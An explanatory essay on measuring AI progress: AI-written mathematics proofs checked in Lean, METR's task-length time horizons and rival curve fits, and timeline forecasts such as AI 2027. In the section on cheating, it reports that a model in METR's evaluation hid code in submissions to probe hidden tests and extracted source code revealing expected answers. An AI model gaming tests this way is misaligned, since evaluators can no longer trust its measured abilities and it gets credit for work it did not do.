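The evidence looked very different a month later, on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* introduced 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each family answers one problem, about 9 per cent of the problems led to a published result. The average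 result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others.

About 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but he worries about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether it fails at random or always on problems that need a new idea.

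Later announcements followed the same pattern. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Proving this is the first half of a problem with a million-dollar prize. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet released.

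On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs of Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 claim that some formulas are easy to define but impossible to compute efficiently. Both companies included Lean versions, and three separate checking programs accepted Anthropic's. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that no full review by human mathematicians was yet on record.

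If most of these results stand, they refute the claim that machines can't make original discoveries. They also fit Boden's scheme fairly well. The Yang–Mills proof shows exploratory creativity at a level few people reach. It extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans could have finished the work by the 1990s. Root.cz reports that many of the November results share a new framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are many-dimensional tables of numbers. If mathematicians adopt the framework for their own problems, it will be a candidate for transformational creativity.

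The model may even have shown some taste in choosing problems. Some of the questions were very specific or went against expert opinion, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI didn't answer *Scientific American*'s question about this.

### What a checker leaves out

A proof checker establishes that a formal statement follows from the rules, but people still have to confirm that it is the statement they wanted. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the prize problems, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but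 readers of the paper are studying a different argument.

Lean can't show who had an idea first either, because a proof can be valid no matter whose idea it was. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

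People also have to judge value. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, read 30 of the October manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant. But the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin found 16 problems he had worked on for years, according to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*. This is strong evidence of value because he had chosen those problems before any machine solved them.

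Verified discovery is still a much better test of creativity than a panel's first impressions, because a persuasive but empty idea fails verification. But the result is hard to extend to other fields. A model that works with Lean can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that passes, using only computing power. Much of its success may depend on that constant, reliable feedback, and a biologist or a historian has nothing similar. AI research falls in between, since a program can score a new training method but not a choice of research direction or a whole paper by an AI agent.

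Without a checker, developers might train models on experts' opinions instead. In a comparable experiment, AlphaGo Zero's designers trained a second network to imitate strong human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did but was much worse at winning. A model trained to please reviewers could likewise earn high marks for taste from them without choosing better projects.

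### Testing judgement without a checker

The 2025 follow-up by Si and his colleagues has the best design so far for fields where results can't be checked automatically, but a larger and longer study is needed. In such a study, models and experienced researchers would propose projects from the same published information. A funder would assign the proposals at random to teams that didn't know whether a model or a person had written them. Some years later, judges who also didn't know would count how many of the findings other laboratories had reproduced and used.

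If 10 per cent of the human proposals led to something useful and 15 per cent of the AI ones did, the study would need nearly 700 projects from each source to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would be cheaper for researchers to ask people and models to forecast which of several planned experiments will work, and then score the forecasts. This would measure judgement about other people's ideas, a large part of scientific taste, but not the ability to think of the experiment.

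Repeating either study with successive models would test the objection directly. If the share of useful projects or the accuracy of the forecasts rose along with Epoch's index, the index would be tracking judgement as well as the skills it tests. If neither measure improved while the index rose by 15 points a year, the critics would be right that the curve leaves out something essential. Getting an answer in biology will be slow because many experiments take months or years.

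## What the record of task lengths supports

The most cited curve in the debate over an AI explosion shows the length of the tasks AI can complete. It comes from METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, researchers and Wall Street investors study it for signs that progress is speeding up or slowing down, and AI companies compete for the highest score. The curve has been close to exponential since 2019, so the main question is how far ahead anyone can safely extend it.

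### How METR measures a time horizon

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR compares models released years apart. METR combined three sets of tasks and measured the difficulty of every task by how long it takes a skilled person. These times range from a few seconds to a working day or more.

METR starts by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. It then runs each AI model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people time t, the model's chance of success is:

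p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Statisticians call this a logistic regression on the logarithm of task length. The chance of success is 50 per cent when t equals h, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. This S-curve describes one model's results on tasks of different lengths and is not evidence about whether progress over the years follows one.

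Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that tracks the results, says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

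METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) focuses on task length because AI agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and one error ruins the task, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5 per cent the figure is 138 steps, and at 99.75 per cent it is 277. The task length doubles each time even though the gain in accuracy shrinks, so whether progress looks exponential can depend on whether it is measured by task length or by accuracy per step.

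### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The table gives the values METR (2026) published in January for Time Horizon 1.1, its enlarged set of tasks, followed by two later measurements.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
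| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 (evaluated) | at least 16 hours | – |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical fit, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The value for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 320 minutes to 293. METR calculated the January doubling times from the older figures, so the projections below start from 320 minutes.

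In early September, the last model on METR's tracker was still Mythos Preview. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds far longer tasks and finds some capabilities still improving exponentially.

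### Three windows

METR's January release gives doubling times of 196.5 days for data since 2019, 130.8 for data since 2023 and 88.6 for data since 2024. The next table extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025.

| Data used | Doubling time | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 70 hours | 3,300 hours |
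| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 255 hours | 85,000 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 1,610 hours | 8.5 million hours |

The three exponential forecasts use the same organisation's data and differ only in the starting date. After two years, the task lengths they predict range from less than two working weeks to about 40. After five years, the range is from under two working years to more than 4,000.

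The starting date matters so much because progress came unevenly. The horizon grew by less than half between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, then 64-fold over the next eighteen months. A trend measured from 2024 is the fastest because it starts just as the slow period ends. Extrapolating from the slow period alone would have given a horizon of about eight minutes for late 2025.

The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its original 170 tasks with the current 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. Lower early estimates and higher late ones make the trend steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Even with the period and the tasks fixed, the interval around 131 days runs from 107 to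 161, which would give task lengths of about 120 to 600 hours after two years.

So far, forecasters who relied on the long-run trend have guessed too low. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. By 5 March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, so she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast looked much too conservative. In May METR added Mythos Preview, which it had evaluated in March, at 16 hours or more. The three trends implied only about 8, 10 and 14 hours for March.

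A few months of fast progress don't show which rate will last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could increase spending on this quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. If it started at 1 per cent of computing power and grew tenfold a year while the total grew threefold, it would take up 37 per cent after three years and could not continue at that rate for another full year without exceeding the total.

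### A logistic through the same record

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) challenges the exponential trend. It fits a single logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint is 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth has been slowing since then. Kwa and colleagues had put the midpoint of their own logistic curve far in the future. METR now avoids fitting one, because small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings.

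The logistic fits the data closely. Its mean squared error is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so its typical error is about 5 minutes instead of 18. But Ge and colleagues compared the two curves by their errors in minutes, which they had fitted the logistic to minimise, while METR had fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair.

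Measuring the error in minutes makes the latest models count far more than the rest. If a curve misses a 5-minute horizon by 10 per cent, the error is half a minute, or 0.25 when squared. The same percentage miss on a 170-minute horizon is 17 minutes, or 289 when squared, so it counts more than a thousand times as much. A curve could give two minutes for a model whose real horizon is two seconds, and this sixtyfold mistake would add only about 4 to the total squared error. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage misses count about equally. The fitted logistic therefore mostly describes the models released after late 2024, whose horizons in minutes rose in a fairly straight line, like the middle of an S-curve.

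A logistic's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, so we can test this one against later models. METR's estimates on the original tasks were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July. The fitted curve must have been at about 100 minutes at its midpoint in June, which puts its ceiling at a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the following February, and Mythos Preview at least 16. The new tasks raised some estimates, including GPT-5's by 55 per cent, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion would put it at only about five hours. That is still just below the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, so the single logistic has failed as a forecast.

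A logistic curve also doesn't match the shape of METR's record of task lengths. On a logarithmic chart, a logistic curve gets flatter over time, but METR's record got steeper after 2024. Noise could make a constant growth rate look like an accelerating one.

Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic abilities and one for the reasoning skills that developers began to train into models in 2024. The curves' midpoints are 21 November 2024 and 6 June 2026. The combined model's mean squared error is 204, also lower than the exponential's, though it has more parameters to adjust. It can explain why growth sped up, because a second technology arrived, and it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 before levelling off.

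This model allows for high horizons in early 2026, so it passes tests that the single logistic fails, but it still has a ceiling. By June 2026 the first curve has nearly flattened and the second is halfway up, so the horizon can do little more than double after that. METR's long-run trend was at roughly 10 hours in mid-2026, which suggests a ceiling of about 20 hours. If METR measures horizons well above that with its longer tasks, this model will have failed too, at least with its present midpoints. Its supporters could then add a third S-curve for some newer technology. With enough added curves, the model would fit any history, and its only forecast would be that progress ends when breakthroughs stop.

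Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to produce a rigorous forecast, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. The conference version's blunter title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), claims more than the fits can support. The failure of their first curve doesn't make the exponential a reliable long-range forecast either. Two formulas matched the same record well, but their forecasts differed about threefold by mid-2026.

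### Few long tasks, and models that cheat

The newest values are also the least certain. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of these, relying on estimates for the rest. Opus 4.6's interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, an increase that would take about 16 months at one doubling every 131 days. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Lee (2026) suggested in April, in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the chart might soon be obsolete.

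Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect individual horizons. METR leaves out failed human attempts and treats each average time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without these simplifications. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how quickly they double.

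ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. The measured horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the true trend would be faster than the measured one.

Cheating is a bigger problem. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model METR had run with the same standard software.

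METR's estimate of Sol's horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. That 24-fold difference is about as large as the gap between the fastest and slowest trends after two years. METR did not consider its June figures robust. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible.

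By September, METR was also relying on other tests. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) based its capability testing on five difficult tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR can learn a lot about one model from such tests, but they don't add a data point to the task-length trend.

### What a higher success rate costs

A 50 per cent horizon is a poor guide to what a model can do unsupervised, because the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. When METR first measured GPT-5, on the original tasks, it put the 50 per cent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the 80 per cent horizon was only 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best models.

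Those two numbers give a β of about 0.8 in METR's equation, which implies a 99 per cent horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons is also wider than step-by-step errors alone would produce. If every step carried the same small risk, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent one, but GPT-5's was less than a fifth. In METR's detailed results for tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This split may explain the wider gap, and it means that GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon depends partly on which kinds of task METR included.

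METR reports that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates. If that continues, the 80 per cent horizon will reach any given length after the 50 per cent horizon does. Using the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons, the delay is about seven months on the fastest of the three trends and sixteen on the slowest. But the ratio may not be stable. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, before the March correction, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50 per cent and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of nearly 14 to 1.

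### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this makes the chart almost worthless as evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten humanity. He points to METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. For example, the tasks don't involve other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

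The objection about the sample mainly concerns the height of the line, and ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests that the height matters less for the trend. The objection that the tasks are too tidy is stronger. METR itself has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of tasks in actual research work that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, that share rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. In a separate breakdown, success varied from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

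These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. If we treat the two groups of tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, METR's type of curve gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. METR's horizons for the best models that spring were 12 hours or more. The horizon is therefore far shorter in real work, but the implied doubling time is about five months, within the range of METR's three trends. That makes Witkin's verdict too harsh, because results on the tidy tasks seem to reflect something about the pace of progress in messier work.

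The 80 per cent horizon looks much less impressive. The same calculation puts it at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, although this extends the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data. Naam similarly argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80 per cent horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart, and that the gap is widening. Agents may have become able to finish more long tasks some of the time without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

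Scores were also low on GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. It has realistic tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law, each with an eight-hour limit. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent of the tasks, and every model scored zero in law. Safety filters that block some requests lowered the scores in certain fields. The result can't be converted into a horizon because the eight-hour limit applies to the AI's working time, and a single round of results can't show a trend.

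METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### One year ahead and five

The record supports the claim that the longest tidy software tasks the best models complete half the time will probably become several times longer over the next year. METR's three trends imply yearly growth in this length by factors of about 4, 7 and 17, and even the slowest would be a large change. The record doesn't support the same claim about tasks completed reliably, or about work that needs judgement.

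The record supports only conditional claims about capabilities five years ahead. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues forecast that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month, or about 167 working hours. Starting from Opus 4.5, the three trends reach that length in early 2027, September 2027 and mid-2028, so the forecast doesn't depend on the choice of window. It depends on growth continuing, and a model with a ceiling near 20 hours also fitted the data through 2025. Forecasts of tasks that would take people decades depend on both the choice of window and continued growth.

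Telling whether the curve is exponential or logistic will require longer tasks, not just more tasks of the present length. At its midpoint, a logistic is half as high as the exponential it resembled early on. METR's upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its best estimate, so a single measurement that uncertain might not reveal the difference. The exponential is three times as high as the logistic one early doubling time after the midpoint, and five times as high after two. A slowdown should therefore become clear about six to thirteen months after the midpoint, depending on the doubling time, if METR has tasks long enough to measure it.

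Such tasks are expensive to time. If three people each attempted 30 tasks of 160 hours, they would need 14,400 hours, or about seven working years. If preparing, completing and checking the first attempt took 160 days, the models' horizons would grow by a factor of about 3.5 in that time on the fastest trend. METR could save money by using experts' estimates, as it has for most long tasks, but any bias that grew with task length would bend the curve.

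Researchers could also publish forecasts from an exponential, a logistic and a two-curve formula before the next group of AI models comes out. They would then score all three on the same tasks, measuring errors in logarithms and applying a fixed rule for cheating. Repeating the test on a constant sample of real projects, with people judging the results and separate figures for 50 and 80 per cent success, would show whether messy work follows the same curve or a slower one.

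## What forecasting models add to a trend

METR's trend shows how fast the length of tasks AI can complete has grown, but not what length would be enough to replace a programmer or a researcher. To predict when that will happen, a forecasting model adds a guess at the required length and assumptions about whether growth will speed up or slow down before AI reaches it.

The best-known example is the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors at the forecasting group AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In the scenario, AI takes over all coding and then reaches superintelligence over the course of 2027.

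### How the AI 2027 model works

The model that supports the scenario, set out in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), forecasts when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is a system that could use 5 per cent of a company's computing power to run 30 agents for every human engineer, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The simpler of the paper's two forecasting methods has six steps.

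1. Start from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent success, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Assume a doubling time of 4.5 months. This is a compromise between about 7 months for the data since 2019 and 3.5 months for the data since 2024.
3. Choose a shape. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance to a constant doubling time, 45 per cent to doublings that each take 10 per cent less time than the last, and 10 per cent to doublings that each take 10 per cent longer.
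4. Decide what horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland chose ten years of working time, and Jurkovic chose a month and a half.
5. Add about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models than the ones they release.
6. Let AI speed up the research. In Lifland's version, progress in algorithms gradually accelerates until it is 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives.

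The first four steps already give very different dates. The table counts from March 2025 and uses each forecaster's central values.

| Shape of growth | Ten years required (Lifland) | A month and a half required (Jurkovic) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | April 2031 | December 2028 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | April 2028 | August 2027 |

Step 6, the assumed speed-up from AI research, also has a large effect. Without it, Lifland's dates after step 5 would be about July 2028 if doublings shorten and July 2031 if they don't. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the complete calculation with median inputs gives January 2027 and September 2028, which is a year and a half earlier in the first case and nearly three years earlier in the second.

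Lifland and Jurkovic calculated probabilities by giving most inputs a range, running the calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn values, and counting how often each date came up. Both forecasters' medians fell in 2027. After allowing for factors outside their models, such as geopolitics, Lifland's median moved to 2030 and Jurkovic's to 2028, while three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch arrived at 2033.

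Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come well before the median. For example, if 2027 has a 20 per cent chance and each of the next eight years has 10 per cent, 2027 is the most likely year but the median is 2030.

### Which inputs are measurements

Only the starting horizon is measured directly. The doubling time is estimated from data, but Lifland and Jurkovic had to decide how much weight to give each period. The rest is mostly judgement, and the required horizon is the most uncertain part. Lifland's 80 per cent range for it ran from one month to 1,200 years. The two ends are nearly 14 doublings apart, or more than five years of progress at 4.5 months per doubling.

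Part of the difficulty is converting between real work and METR's tidier tasks. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle about six months of real work, which he converted to ten years on METR's scale.

The second method is meant to avoid this by replacing one large guess with several smaller ones. Forecasters list the skills an AI would still lack after mastering a set of research engineering tasks, and estimate how many months an AI would need to gain each one. Jurkovic, for example, estimated 3 months for learning to work without automatic feedback, while Lifland estimated 6 and the FutureSearch forecasters 18.

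### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. One of its main objections was to the curve in which each doubling is shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total. The horizon therefore reaches infinity in December 2028, whatever its starting length and however long a task the superhuman coder needs to complete.

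Assuming that doubling times shorten makes the measured horizon almost irrelevant to the forecast date. Suppose METR had found a horizon of 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes. Under Lifland's ten-year requirement, the date would move by less than four months with shortening doublings, compared with more than two years with a constant doubling time. Lifland argues that someone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the chance of shortening doublings, but this adjusts one judgement to correct for the effect of another.

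titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the record closely, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data and conceded a bug in how its program increased the research speed-up over time. In Lifland and Jurkovic's example, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end. Halfway through, the speed-up should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. Correcting this moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder about nine months later. All the corrections together, including some from another critic, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about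 55 to 30 per cent.

The forecasters defended their assumption that doubling times shorten, and said they should have given it more weight. An AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because METR measures tasks by how long they take people. Doubling at a steady rate never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the doubling times must shorten at some point. They also argued that someone who can manage a thousand-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-thousand-year one.

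The first argument is reasonable about where the curve must end up, but it doesn't show when the bend begins. The horizon could double steadily for ten more years and then shoot upwards. Neither argument gives a reason to assume a reduction of 10 per cent per doubling rather than 2 or 20 per cent, and these rates would give very different dates.

titotal's wider objection was that people shouldn't base life decisions on models without strong theory or a good record of matching data. Lifland answered that nobody can avoid taking a position. Someone who starts law school without thinking about AI is in effect betting that it won't transform legal work soon. That is a good reason to write assumptions down, though it doesn't make the resulting date any more reliable.

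### A new model and a five-year shift

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The new one tracks "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and divides progress into three stages. AI first automates coding, then acquires "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), and finally improves itself without human researchers.

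With median inputs, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The forecasters attribute about two of those five years to a smaller research speed-up before full automation, partly because they now allowed for ideas getting harder to find. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, as did treating experiments as a separate input. Revised estimates of other inputs added another year, including about 0.6 years because 80 per cent horizons grew more slowly than expected. Most of the shift came from changes to the model rather than new measurements.

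The choice of curve could still move the forecast by about five years. Kokotajlo's inputs gave a date of about 2029 for an automated coder, which he defines as AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers. When he changed only the curve's shape, to a steady exponential, the date moved to 2034. A steady exponential with the faster doubling time of recent years gave 2030.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one. This was a change of judgement, since nobody had measured an automated coder in the meantime. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, the rate he was then considering, it would reach the lower target about six months sooner. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and faster measured growth also contributed to that shift.

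### From task length to speed-up

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, rather than time horizons. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. Raising the final uplift to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. This makes a required uplift a better basis for a forecast than a required horizon, which could be a month or a thousand years.

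But the forecast now depends on an uncertain estimate of present uplift. An internal survey at Anthropic put uplift at 4, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because keen users of AI were less likely to take part. With the same doubling time, the forecast date is September 2027 if present uplift is 4 and May 2029 if it is 1.2.

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident after noticing that estimates based on task length, uplift and company revenue all gave nearly the same date for an automated coder. The same person chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent estimates. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

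### A surprise in November

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent.

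A surprise of that size is evidence against the model as well as evidence of faster progress. Suppose someone was 80 per cent confident in the model in August, and thought there was an even chance of such a speed-up if the model was wrong. After seeing the speed-up, their confidence in the model should fall to about 24 per cent or less. They could avoid this conclusion by doubting the estimated speed-up, since METR would not have been surprised by a true rate anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one.

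The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion. They kept using it, but discarded the simulations that didn't match the new estimate. In the rest, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, meaning a system that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI, was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. This filtering picks better inputs, but it keeps the equations that made the observation look so unlikely.

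Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development; Lifland's median had been about 2030. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with moving the forecast earlier but put the chance of such a system in 2027 at under 50 per cent.

### Panels, platforms and surveys

Other organisations ask people for dates instead of building a model. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the experts gave a median 80 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100, and a median arrival year of 2050 if it does. Together, these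 imply only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), so quoting the date alone overstates the experts' confidence.

Anyone can submit and revise forecasts on the website Metaculus. In July 2026, the site showed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second question has harder criteria, including a robot that can assemble a model car.

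The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at AI conferences. The AI Futures Project reports that in the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so most of that 69-year gap must come from how the questions were worded. Answers also changed when the survey gave a year and asked for the probability of an event by then, instead of giving a probability and asking for the year.

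| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI replaces all human AI researchers, with no deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
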